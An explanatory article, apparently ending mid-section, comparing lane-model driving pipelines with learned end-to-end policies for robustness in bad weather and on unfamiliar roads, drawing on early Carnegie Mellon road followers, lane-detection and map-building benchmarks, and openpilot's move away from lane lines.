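# Learned driving without a lane model versus modular pipelines: which copes better with weather and unfamiliar roads

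## What is being compared, and what counts as robust

Developers have used two main designs to make a car find the road and steer along it. A modular pipeline splits the work into perception, planning and control, and passes data between them in structures that people defined in advance. One of these structures is usually a lane model, which describes the lane's geometry explicitly, for example as a fitted curve with a width. The planner uses it to decide where to drive. A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor input into a path or a steering command without a planner that uses explicit lanes. Both designs go back to the 1980s, and most self-driving cars today combine elements of the two.

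People in the field disagree about which design copes better with rain, snow, fog and darkness, and with roads whose markings have worn away. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* reports a growing consensus that systems trained from sensor to driving output can outperform traditional ones in highly variable surroundings. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* reports the opposite concern from Missy Cummings, a professor of AI and robotics at George Mason University, that such systems do well in near-normal conditions but could fail badly when the scene no longer matches patterns they have seen before. Neither claim comes with a test result. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the lack of standardised benchmarks among the field's open problems.

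### One camera frame through each design

Take a frame that shows a gentle right-hand bend on a two-lane road. In a modular pipeline, perception software first picks out the pixels that belong to painted lines. From the camera's height and tilt it converts those pixels into positions on the ground, and then it fits a curve through them, for instance

x(y) = x₀ + m·y + ½·κ·y²

Here y is the distance ahead of the car, x the sideways position of the line at that distance, x₀ its position right beside the car, m the slope of the line relative to the car's heading, and κ its curvature. The planner uses these numbers and shifts the curve by half a lane width to get a path down the middle of the lane. The controller converts the path into a wheel angle. If the bend has a radius of 200 metres (κ = 0.005 per metre) and the car has 2.8 metres between its axles, the front wheels must turn by about arctan(2.8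 × 0.005), or 0.8 of a degree. An engineer can stop the process after any step and check the number against the road.

In the learned policy, the same frame enters as a grid of brightness values. Layers of weighted sums turn the grid into a steering angle or a row of points for the car to follow, without any built-in definition of a lane. In the simplest kind of training, imitation learning, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match what a recorded human driver did. The trained network may respond to the painted lines, but also to a kerb, a row of parked cars or anything else in the training images that coincided with the right steering. The activations between input and output have no agreed meaning for an engineer to inspect.

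In symbols, the two designs compute

modular pipeline: u = C(P(E(I)))

learned policy: u = π(I; θ)

where I is the image, u the steering command, E the perception step that returns the lane model, P the planner, C the controller, and θ the network's weights. Imitation learning typically looks for the θ that makes the sum of (π(Iᵢ; θ) − uᵢ)² over all recorded frames as small as possible, with uᵢ the human driver's steering in frame i.

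Much of the argument over robustness is about E(I). The lane model holds only a handful of numbers, and the planner receives nothing else from the image. Kapse describes a similar problem with an object detector that passes on a box and a class label but drops the surrounding context, which the planner might have needed. But a narrow model can also help. Software that assumes a smooth curve of constant width can continue the lane across a gap in the paint, where a less constrained method might find nothing or the wrong thing.

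### The Carnegie Mellon road followers

Around 1990, Navlab, a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, ran both designs. Two of its road followers, SCARF and YARF, fitted explicit road models, while a third, ALVINN, had none. *First Year End Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1990) describes all three.

SCARF (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following) handled dirt tracks, bicycle paths and unlined streets. It shrank each colour image to about 60 by 64 pixels and compared every pixel with eight colour classes, four for the road and four for its surroundings, so that sunlit asphalt, wet patches and fallen leaves could each have their own class. It modelled the road as a triangle in the image with its tip on the horizon and a base of fixed width, so it only had to find the column of the tip and the skew of the triangle. Each pixel added to the score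 of every candidate road position that contained it, and pixels classified with more confidence counted for more. SCARF passed the best-scoring candidate to a path planner and recalculated the road colours for the next frame (Crisman and Thorpe, *SCARF*, 1993).

YARF (Yet Another Road Follower) was designed for marked roads. One tracker searched for the yellow centre line by its hue, and another for the white edge lines as bright bars of an expected width. YARF modelled the road as a cross-section swept along a curve. On one test road, the cross-section had a white stripe 358 centimetres to one side of the double yellow line and another 403 centimetres to the other. YARF approximated the curve with a parabola much like the one above, fitted to the points from the three latest frames. It drove Navlab at up to 15 kilometres an hour.

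ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) turned an image directly into a steering command. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that is tiny by present standards, with 960 inputs from a 30 by 32 image, 5 hidden units, and 30 outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The steering command was the centre of mass of the activation around the strongest output. An earlier version also took in a laser rangefinder image and had 45 direction outputs, but Pomerleau simplified it after experience on the road. The network learned while a person drove the Navlab van at about 4 miles an hour for about five minutes. It could then steer at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour, processing 25 images a second. SCARF processed about one image every three seconds, according to Broggi and Bertè's *Vision-Based Road Detection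 in Automotive Systems*.

Broggi and Bertè also note that SCARF assumes a triangular road shape, so detection fails when the road curves sharply or changes width. ALVINN did not make this assumption, but Thorpe and Kanade describe a different limit. Its network had no variable for road width, so nobody could adapt it to a road twice as wide but otherwise identical by changing one value.

On weather, the evidence from these years favours neither approach. An early ALVINN drove a 400-metre wooded path in snow, rain, sun and cloud at up to 1.8 metres a second. But it had been trained on 1,200 simulated road scenes with a wide variety of weather and lighting, so its designer had prepared it for bad weather, and the result covers only one short path. Thorpe and Kanade report that SCARF, which has an explicit road model, followed the path up a Pittsburgh hill in a wide variety of weather and road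 conditions. It also kept to a forest track that differed from the ground around it mainly in having fewer leaves. Neither report gives failure counts by weather. SCARF does show that a pipeline with an explicit road model need not depend on painted markings, since its perception step can use the colour of the surface instead.

ALVINN drove successfully on dirt roads, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, but Pomerleau trained a separate network for each, having found this more efficient than training one for all of them. The results show how quickly ALVINN could learn a new kind of road from a human driver, but they are weaker evidence that a network trained on one kind would have worked on another.

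Both designs could follow the wrong feature. The group's first road follower searched for strong parallel edges. At certain hours, the strongest ones on the bicycle path were the shadows of tree trunks, so the van followed the shadows. ALVINN made a similar mistake on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along one side. It drove well with the ditch on its right, but swerved from side to side in the other direction, with the ditch on its left. Pomerleau examined the network's hidden units and found that they relied heavily on the ditch. He recommended more varied training for the network, whereas the edge-based program needed a better detector.

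### Several differences under one name

Discussions of current systems usually contrast "end-to-end" with "modular", a distinction that covers at least three separate questions: whether the planner takes a lane model as input, whether the developers trained the parts together, and which sensors, maps and training data the system uses.

ALVINN and YARF differed on the first two at once, which makes them easy to treat as one question. They come apart as soon as the perception step and the planner of a pipeline are both neural networks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

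u = C(P(E(I; θ₁); θ₂))

A developer can train θ₁ on labelled lanes, freeze it, and then train θ₂, or adjust both together to reduce the error in the final driving output, which is end-to-end training. In the second case, E may still return lanes that a person can inspect. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon whom Yoshida interviewed, includes in this class a single large network with one output branch for objects and another for planning. The industry calls this class "modular end-to-end", as opposed to "monolithic" systems, which have no internal blocks. McKinsey makes the same distinction. It says that jointly trained modules keep intermediate outputs that engineers can check but may lose information where the modules meet, while a monolithic network avoids that loss but needs far more data and is much harder to validate.

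The use of machine learning no longer separates the two designs, because almost every modular pipeline now has learned perception. McKinsey describes the oldest driver-assistance systems as mostly hand-coded rules with a little machine learning inside the layers, whereas Koopman describes a modular system as a sequence of machine-learning stages. The neural network that finds the lane lines is trained on images. If those images contained little snow, snow is a distribution shift for it (a difference between training conditions and road conditions), just as it would be for a learned policy.

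Developers' statements from 2025 and 2026 place their systems at different points along this range, with Tesla and the British company Wayve nearest the monolithic end. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, describing the company's system as one continuously trained network in which "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the correction signals used in training, so he is describing joint training, but the quote doesn't establish whether the network also computes lanes as an intermediate step. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, presents his company's software, which it sells to car makers, as part of the same move to end-to-end networks.

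General Motors has chosen an explicit mix of modular and end-to-end design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes shared encoders that learn end to end, with separate decoders that produce tracks of other vehicles and a human-readable map. The planner receives both the map and the encoders' internal features, so it doesn't depend solely on an explicit description of the road. A final layer of guardrails checks the planned path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, rates this design above modular and pure end-to-end ones but gives no measurements to support the ratings. Bosch's technology chief, Mathias Pillin, has similarly argued for keeping perception, fusion and planning as distinct blocks that engineers can train together or in loops.

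Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is the hardest company to classify by reputation, because its system combines features of both approaches although many people consider it the standard example of a modular system. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that pass learned features to one another and are trained by backpropagation through the whole system. The system also uses explicit objects and "roadgraph elements", the company's term for pieces of road layout. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* bases the conclusion in its title on that description. Waymo (2026) also describes fast sensor fusion for immediate control and a slower vision-language model for reasoning about unusual scenes. The company still argues against relying on a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no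 AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, objected that even the largest AI models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

Differences in sensors and maps, the third question, would confound a direct comparison of these two companies. Tesla's system uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar (laser ranging) or high-definition maps, according to a profile of Elluswamy published with *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Waymo's uses lidar, radar and cameras, as its research head Dragomir Anguelov discusses in TWIML AI's *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov*. If a Waymo car outdrove a Tesla in fog, the reason might be the radar, the training data or the explicit road layout, and an observer could not tell which from the result alone. It is more informative to compare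 one system before and after a change, such as the removal of lane lines from the planner of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

Such changes also make evidence go out of date. Koopman says a Waymo taxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim to carry over the old safety record would be suspect. A claim to carry over a record of driving in rain would be suspect for the same reason.

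### Three measures of robustness

Robustness here means how much driving performance survives a stated distribution shift. The word "stated" matters, because the same rain can be a shift for one system and routine for another that trained on thousands of wet drives. Once the shift is clear, the tester needs a score. Let S(c) be the share of test routes that a system completes in condition c, the kind of score that a 2017 comparison in the driving simulator CARLA used. Three measures then suggest themselves:

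absolute drop: D(c) = S(clear) − S(c)

retained share: R(c) = S(c) / S(clear)

worst-condition performance: W = the smallest S(c) among all tested conditions

The following figures are invented. System A completes 95% of routes in clear weather and 76% in rain. System B completes 80% and 72%.

| System | Clear | Rain | Absolute drop | Retained share | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 80% | 76% |
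| B | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 90% | 72% |

B is the more robust system by both absolute drop and retained share. But A completes more routes in both rain and dry weather, so it is the better choice for any mix of wet and dry days. The rain column is the relevant one for choosing a car. B is worth studying for anyone who wants to know which design loses less performance in rain, although it might not keep its 90% retained share if its developers raised its clear-weather score.

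Retained share is the easiest of the three to misuse. A system that completes one route in ten, whatever the weather, has a retained share of 100%. The size of the change also depends on whether successes or failures are counted. In the example, A loses a fifth of its successes, but its failures rise from 5% to 24%, nearly fivefold, while B's rise from 20% to 28%, or 1.4 times. Both descriptions are correct, and an advocate can choose between them. For scores where lower is better, such as driver interventions per hundred kilometres, the ratio has to be inverted to mean the same thing.

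Worst-condition performance, W, depends on which conditions are tested. Suppose the example also included fog, where A completes 50% of routes and B 64% (again, invented figures). B now has the higher W, though A remains ahead in clear weather and in rain. Adding a condition can only lower W or leave it unchanged, so comparing two systems' W requires testing both in the same conditions. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to fall below the true worst value, especially in short test series.

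The same formulas apply to unfamiliar roads, with a familiar road in place of clear weather. If a test changes both the road and the weather, a single drop cannot show how much each contributed.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A system's score can also depend heavily on whether its output controls the car. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded or live images and produces a path, which the tester compares with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, in simulation or on a road, and its errors change what it sees next. Thorpe and Kanade report both kinds of test for YARF's stripe detectors. In the open-loop case, the software tracked the stripes while a person steered, and in the closed-loop case its output steered the van.

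Hu (2022) explains in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* why to keep the two apart. Standard training and testing in computer vision assume that each image is independent of the others. This assumption fails for a machine that acts, because its past actions affect what it observes.

A calculation with invented figures shows how far open-loop results and actual driving can diverge. Suppose a policy always aims one degree to the right of the road's direction. Ten metres ahead, its path is 17 centimetres from the human driver's, which looks like good driving in every frame of an open-loop test. If the same policy steers the car and never corrects itself, the car is a metre off its line after 57 metres, or about six seconds at 36 kilometres an hour. By then the camera shows the road from the edge of the lane, a view missing from the network's training data if every training image came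 from the middle of the lane.

Pomerleau encountered this problem with ALVINN. A competent human driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained almost no examples of recovery, and he used software to create them. For every camera image, the software produced 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to either side or pointed up to 6 degrees off. For each one, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line. The calculation relied on the camera's known position above the ground, so ALVINN depended on explicit geometry during training but not while driving.

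Open-loop tests can also count safe driving as error, because a path half a metre from the human driver's may be just as safe. For studying weather, their advantage is that the rain and snow are real and every system can receive exactly the same frames. Closed-loop simulation lets errors build up and allows exact repetition, but the rain is artificial. On a real road, the weather is real and errors have their full effect, but the tester cannot repeat the same snowfall.

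### Scoring a system that stops

Some systems recognise when they can no longer see well enough to drive, and stop or hand over to a person. This is called degradation detection, and the Carnegie Mellon programs had early forms of it. YARF reported a missing stripe if every pixel in a search window had the background colour, and a change in illumination if all of them were much darker or lighter than expected. *The YARF System for Vision-Based Road Following* (Kluge and Thorpe, 1995) shows how the program used such failures to detect intersections and changes in the lanes. SCARF measured its certainty by the votes for the winning road position. Thorpe and Kanade found that few road followers of the time had a similar measure, and warned that a program without one could "hallucinate" a road and drive off the real one.

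The usual scores are poor measures of a system's ability to judge when to stop. In an invented example of 100 runs in fog, System C completes 70, stops safely in 28 and leaves the road in 2, while System D completes 85 and leaves the road in 15. D scores better on completed routes and C on crashes, but a car that never moved would also score well on crashes. A fair record counts completed runs, safe stops and unsafe failures separately. It also notes whether another system or a careful human driver could have continued where the car stopped, because otherwise needless caution looks the same as good judgement.

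A hand-over is even harder to score, because its safety depends on who receives it. In the driver-assistance systems that McKinsey expects to spread fastest, a human supervises throughout and may catch a late warning, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. After a series of crashes, US regulators have asked Tesla whether its cars detect poor visibility early enough. A simple tally would count a warning half a second before the car reaches the verge the same as one a hundred metres before a fog bank, so the tester also has to record how much time remained.

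## How a pipeline built on a lane model loses the road

Whether a car can stop or hand over control in time depends partly on which step of its software has failed. Besides the detection, projection, curve fitting and planning in the earlier example, a practical pipeline tracks the curve from frame to frame. A failure in any of these five steps can make the car lose the road. Cudrano's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Autonomous vehicle heading and centerline displacement estimation via computer vision*, builds all of them except planning and tests them on recordings from a real car.

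### Finding the markings

In Cudrano's system, a neural network estimates how likely each pixel is to be part of a marking. The software keeps the pixels above a threshold and cleans up the result, which leaves a black-and-white image of the paint. Most bad weather disrupts the pipeline at this step.

Worn paint has little contrast with the asphalt, so fewer of its pixels pass the threshold. Snow can hide the paint altogether. A raindrop on the lens blurs or distorts the view behind it and may remove one stretch of line while the rest stays sharp. Low sun can overexpose the image until paint and road are equally white. A wet road can hide real lines and add false ones. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes sunlight on wet asphalt that hides the markings completely, and streetlight reflections in the same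 white and yellow as the paint.

Roadworks cause trouble even in perfect visibility. Temporary lines run beside the old ones, and a detector can correctly detect both without identifying which to follow. On an unmarked road, the network should detect no lines, but it may mistake something else long, thin and pale for one.

Lowering the threshold recovers faint paint but also lets in cracks and reflections. This problem is old. Broggi and Bertè set separate thresholds for the left and right halves of the image, since the light can differ between the two sides of the road. They also describe LANELOK, a General Motors system that generally failed in shadow. Its developer added a method for interpreting shadows, but the method used fixed brightness thresholds, and Broggi and Bertè considered it far from robust.

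The software must then determine which pixels form one line. Cudrano's program places a small search window at the bottom of the image, where the line should start. If the window is empty, the program widens it. Once it finds paint, it narrows the window again and moves it along the expected direction of the line. This lets it ignore false detections off to one side, though it could still follow a false streak that begins inside the window. Cudrano's system had most trouble around chicanes, where the network missed the line in one example and detected the wrong line in another.

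### Projecting them onto the ground

The projection usually assumes flat ground and a known camera height and tilt. A point at distance y then appears at an angle φ below the horizon, with y = h / tan φ, where h is the camera's height. For a camera 1.4 metres up, a point 40 metres away is only 2 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose dips or rises by half a degree, the same pixel corresponds to a point 32 or 53 metres away, but software that does not correct for the change still places it at 40 metres.

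On a straight road, this error makes the lane lines seem to converge or spread apart. For a car in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, an error of half a degree shifts each line by about 0.45 metres at an apparent distance of 40 metres. As long as both lines are visible, the two shifts cancel and the middle of the lane stays where it was. But if snow or wear has removed one line, the planner has to measure half a lane width from the other, and the path shifts by the full 0.45 metres. A calibration error that did no harm on a clear day can therefore move the car off-centre in snow.

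### Fitting the curve

To fit the curve, the software usually chooses its position x₀, slope m and curvature κ to minimise

Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ − m·yᵢ − ½·κ·yᵢ²)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the sideways and forward positions of point i, and wᵢ is its weight, for example the network's confidence in it. Points near the car largely determine x₀ and m, whereas κ depends much more on distant points, which are the hardest to measure. With the camera above and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one row of pixels at 40 metres covers more than a metre of road. Fog, spray and falling snow also hide the distant points first.

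Suppose the fit has the right position and slope but a curvature error of 0.001 per metre, so that a straight road looks like a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre. At 40 metres ahead, the path is off by

½ × 0.001 × 40² = 0.8 metres

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has (3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9 metres of room on each side. At 40 metres ahead, the error is 0.8 metres, which leaves 10 centimetres. The error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 0.2 metres at 20 metres ahead but 1.25 metres at 50. The planner recalculates the path many times before the car gets that far, so a single bad frame does little harm. But at 72 kilometres an hour the car covers 40 metres in two seconds, and an error that lasts that long can put the car at the edge of its lane.

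A very small fitting error can produce a curvature error of this size. If fog hides everything beyond 20 metres, the fitted curve might meet the true line at 5 and 20 metres but bow out by 2.8 centimetres in between, much less than the width of a painted line. Extended to 40 metres, the curve would be 35 centimetres off.

Developers can make the fit steadier by restricting its shape. The German research vehicle VaMoRs modelled the road as a straight line, a curve of constant curvature or a clothoid, which is a curve that tightens at a steady rate, and discarded edges that did not match. According to Broggi and Bertè, it drove at up to 100 kilometres an hour on autobahns, whose lanes have constant width, but shadows, changes in overall lighting and imperfections in the road surface disturbed it. Such restrictions help only on roads that fit them. Cudrano describes a line by its direction at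 each distance along it, which handles bends better than a parabola does. Roadworks that shift the lane sideways within a few metres would still be difficult for any model designed for smooth roads.

### Tracking and planning

Tracking combines the newest fit with what the software expected from earlier frames. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which weights the two by their uncertainty. For a single quantity, such as the distance to the left-hand line, it computes

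new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement. In an invented example, the prediction is 1.80 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the new fit gives 2.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.20. K is then 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the estimate moves to 1.90 metres. The filter has removed four fifths of a sudden half-metre jump.

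This is useful when the paint disappears briefly. Cudrano's system also measures the car's own motion, so it can store the part of the road it has already passed. In a double bend, it used that stored section to estimate the second curve, which it could not have done from the visible part alone. At a fork with a worn marking, the estimate was slightly off for a few frames and then recovered. But the stored section only helps for a short time if snow or glare continues to hide the paint. After two seconds without new measurements, the curvature error in the example above would put the car at the edge of its lane.

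The filter can also slow recovery. If it has followed a false line for several seconds, it will treat the true line as an outlier when that line reappears. The same happens at the start of roadworks, where the lane shifts abruptly sideways.

The planner adds few errors of its own, but it has little information with which to correct errors from earlier stages. If it receives no usable lane, it can briefly continue along the last path, follow the one remaining line or the car in front, slow down, or ask the driver to take over. Developers have to program each of these fallbacks in advance. If none fits the situation, the car can go abruptly from driving well to failing completely, as the modular pipeline did in the 2017 CARLA comparison.

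### Failures that checks can catch, and confident errors

The software can detect many of these failures with three simple checks. It can count the points that support a line, measure how far they lie from the fitted curve (the residuals), and compare the new curve with the prediction. Snow-covered paint leaves too few points, scattered reflections produce large residuals, and a switch from one line to another makes the new curve jump away from the predicted one.

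Each check needs a limit, and a stricter limit rejects more false lines but also more of the genuine lane shifts at roadworks. In the Kalman example, the expected spread between prediction and measurement is √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.22 metres, so the half-metre jump is 2.2 times the expected spread. A filter that rejects anything over twice the spread would ignore the jump, whereas one with a limit of three times the spread would accept it.

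A confident error passes all three checks. It happens when the software follows something as long, continuous and smooth as a lane line, such as a tar seam, the remains of old paint or the edge of a tyre rut in snow. A tar seam might leave the true line at an angle of one degree. A car at 72 kilometres an hour that processes 20 images a second travels one metre per image, and in that metre the seam moves 1.7 centimetres away from the line. The fit still has plenty of points and small residuals, and it doesn't jump between images. After 50 metres, or two and a half seconds, the supposed lane line is 0.87 metres out of place.

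A check on lane width could catch the seam, because the lane would appear 0.87 metres wider or narrower than before. But the check needs the opposite line, which may be under snow or worn away. Tyre ruts are even harder to catch, because they stay the same distance apart. Following them may be sensible, since they show where other cars have driven, but they may not be in the middle of the lane.

### How much lane detectors lose

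Zhang and colleagues measured how much such misleading patterns affect lane detection. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images from CARLA and tested them on 50,292 others, with and without shadows, reflections, road damage or traffic in the way. Their accuracy score is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the true position. For the stricter F1 score, a line is correct only if more than 85% of its points are, and both missed and false lines lower the score.

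Averaged over all detectors, accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points and F1 by 10.5. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.2 points, followed by reflections at 6.9. Reflections reduced F1 the most, by 13.4 points, followed by shadows at 12.8. Road damage, which includes cracks, repairs and tyre marks, reduced accuracy by only 2.6 points and F1 by 3.9. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest of five severity levels and by 19.1 at the strongest.

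Which detector looks more robust also depends on the score. On the altered images, GANet kept 91% of its clean-image accuracy, while SCNN, an older design, kept 94%. But GANet kept more of its F1 score, 82% compared with SCNN's 77%. GANet's absolute scores were higher throughout, and its accuracy on the altered images (80.6%) was higher than SCNN's on the clean ones (69.4%).

These averages may understate the problem of road damage, because a few bad seconds in the wrong place can matter more than a lower score over thousands of images. Zhang and colleagues also put one of the detectors, LaneATT, on a small robot car driving around a tabletop road layout. The car completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions, but only 9 of 40 with added shadows or patches on the road surface. Its crude controller chose between left, right and straight on every half second, so a better planner might have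 prevented some of the failures. The result still shows that a modest loss in perception can go with a very large loss in driving performance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested openpilot in CARLA, in eight pairs of scenes with five repeats. In the road-damage scenes, the car strayed more than 0.285 metres sideways within two and a half seconds in 92% of frames, and in a scene with tyre marks it hit a wall. They treat openpilot as relying on conventional lane detection, but the crash is evidence against lane models only if the tested version still used lane lines for planning. Openpilot's developers have since removed lane lines from its planner.

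All of the benchmark's images are simulated. Zhang and colleagues call the gap to real images small because detectors trained on the simulated images scored only about 5 to 7 F1 points lower on real photographs than detectors trained on the photographs themselves. In the reverse test, a LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple, a set of real motorway images, scored 96.8% on TuSimple but 48.3% on the simulated test set. That drop combines the effects of the misleading patterns and the computer graphics, and these figures can't separate the two. Scores also differ widely between sets of real photographs. LaneATT reached only 76.7% on CULane, where about 72% of images show difficult scenes such as dense traffic or glare, although CULane's roads also differ from TuSimple's.

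Snow on the road reduces lane detection accuracy much more than shadows or cracks do. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 80,000 frames of simulated German rural roads, ranging from clear summer weather to a road with no visible asphalt or paint. The table gives the share of lane points that each of three detectors placed within 5 pixels of the true position, on roads with roadside posts.

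| Detector | Trained in summer, tested in summer | Trained in summer, tested in light snow | Trained in summer, tested in full snow | Trained in snow, tested in full snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 92% | 56% | 4% | 75% |
| RESA | 92% | 55% | 4% | 74% |
| UFLD | 82% | 63% | 62% | 64% |

SCNN and RESA failed almost completely in full snow when trained only on summer roads, but recovered most of their accuracy after training on snow. The winter training set was also three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 75%. Much of the apparent weakness of lane models therefore comes from their training data.

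UFLD reached 62% without either paint or winter training. Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute this to the roads, which always have two lanes of fixed width, so UFLD could learn the usual layout in summer and reproduce it in snow. This helps on such roads, but on a single-track road, or where a third lane begins, UFLD would predict the wrong layout with high confidence.

The detectors' positions were much less accurate on the ground than in the image. Even after training on snow, no detector on these roads placed more than 29% of points within 10 centimetres of their true position in full snow, whereas SCNN placed 94% within that distance in summer. SCNN and RESA did even worse in light snow, at 6%, although more of the paint was visible, which suggests that something other than snow affected the measurement. Ten centimetres is also a strict limit for a car with 0.9 metres of room, and most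 of these results counted as safe at 50 kilometres an hour on a separate safety score.

### Other ways to locate the lane

Because painted lines are the weak point, developers also use the edge of the asphalt, kerbs and guard rails to locate the road. These can replace a missing line, but snow buries the asphalt edge and kerbs, and the distance from the edge to the lane varies from road to road.

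Gamerdinger and colleagues tested a more reliable edge, the white posts that stand half a metre outside the markings on German rural roads. Their method detects the posts, draws a smooth curve through them and shifts it inwards by half a metre. With posts found by the lidar detector PV-RCNN, it placed 52% to 74% of lane points within 10 centimetres in snow, and it did about as well when the detector had trained only on summer scenes. Two camera-based detectors trained in summer found no posts, because the posts were white against the snow. With winter training, one of them, Faster R-CNN, reached 57% to 73%, but simulated snowfall cut this to 9% in medium and full snow. The posts are about 30 metres apart, so often only one more is in range, and extending the curve more than 10 metres beyond the last post caused significant errors. The method also needs a road with posts and a standard width.

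A car with a stored map doesn't need to see the paint, provided it can find its own position from buildings, poles or satellite signals. Any error in that position shifts the car's path by the same amount. If the car is half a metre further left than it has calculated, it has 0.4 metres of room on that side instead of 0.9. Maps also go out of date at roadworks, where the camera already has to choose between two sets of lines.

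Radar works much better than a camera in fog and heavy rain. It detects vehicles and guard rails well but gets almost no echo from flat paint, so it locates obstacles more easily than lanes. Lidar can measure kerbs and often detects paint by its brightness, but wet ground weakens the lidar's echoes, and falling snow scatters light back towards the sensor.

Other networks describe the road in more detail than a single fitted curve can. Lane-topology networks predict which lanes connect, so they can represent forks and junctions that a parabola cannot. Online map builders use the car's sensors to draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as seen from above. Both approaches remove the assumption of one smooth lane, but they still need detectable features to infer the layout from.

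In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) added simulated weather and sensor faults, at three levels of severity, to nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. Their benchmark, MapBench, covers 31 map builders and variants. It scores them from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which combines how many map elements a system finds with how many false ones it adds. The table gives the percentage of its score on the unaltered recordings that each system retained.

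| Map builder | Sensor | Clean score | Fog | Darkness | Wet ground | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Cameras | 50.3 | 77% | 46% | not tested | 8% |
| StreamMapNet | Cameras | 63.4 | 83% | 57% | not tested | 14% |
| HIMap | Cameras | 65.5 | 87% | 62% | not tested | 8% |
| MapTR | Lidar | 33.4 | 60% | not applicable | 57% | 29% |
| HIMap | Lidar | 44.3 | 60% | not applicable | 56% | 36% |

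Snow was by far the worst weather for the cameras. HIMap's camera version fell from 65.5 to about 5, while the lidar version fell from 44.3 to about 16. This does not prove that lidar handles real snow better, because the simulated snow for each sensor came from a different formula and may not have been equally heavy. The camera snow was an image effect that added flakes and blur to photographs of ordinary roads. It can hide the lane lines, but it doesn't reproduce ploughed banks or tyre ruts.

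Better training helped MapTR in darkness and fog but not in snow. When Hao and colleagues varied the brightness and colour of its training images, the share of its clean score that it retained rose from 31% to 46% in darkness and from 60% to 77% in fog, but stayed at about 8% in snow. Training for 110 passes through the data instead of 24 raised the clean score from 50.3 to 58.7, but the share retained in snow fell from 7.7% to 3.7%. A network can learn to compensate for changes in brightness because the lane lines are still in the picture, but heavy snow removes that information.

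Combining cameras and lidar does not automatically provide a backup either. The combined version of MapTR had learned to depend on both inputs. It scored 62.5 with both sensors but only 20.4 when the lidar data were missing, while the version designed for cameras alone scored 50.3 with the same images.

A follow-up by Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, addressed this weakness by randomly switching off one sensor during training. It also changed how the network combines data from the two sensors and removed random parts of the images and lidar data. With all three changes, MapTR retained 93% of its clean score when some cameras failed, up from 79%. In fog, the new and old versions retained nearly the same share, 69% and 68%. When the two sensors were out of alignment, the new version retained less than the old one, 63% against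 69%. In snow, the retained share rose from 19.6% to 23.8%. Because the new version's clean score was also higher, MapTR's score in snow rose from about 12 to 17 points, compared with 71.5 on clean data.

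## How a learned policy loses the road

A learned policy can steer without detecting lane lines, but it can still lose track of the road. The driver-assistance software openpilot is a useful case because its developer, the American company comma.ai, ran it using lane lines for years, then stopped relying on them. Openpilot runs on a device behind the windscreen, finds the road with cameras and steers an ordinary production car while the driver supervises.

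### From lane lines to a learned path

comma.ai began with plain imitation. Its founder George Hotz, who writes as geohot, describes in *Imitation Learning* a first network that predicted the steering angle from each image. It drove on a motorway for perhaps ten seconds before the car drifted to one side of the lane. He corrected it with a second network that predicted the positions of the two lane lines:

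steering = f(I) − α · (l + r) / 2

Here f(I) is the first network's output, l and r are the sideways positions of the left and right lines relative to the car, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the car is in the middle of the lane, l and r cancel out. Otherwise the second term steers it back.

comma.ai therefore added lane lines to openpilot to stop drift, and could not remove them without finding another way to stop it. According to *Autonomy*, by the company's head of autonomy, Harald Schäfer, openpilot at first used a learned path only where the lane lines were unclear. In March 2021, comma.ai released a model that could steer without lane lines, as an option that drivers had to switch on.

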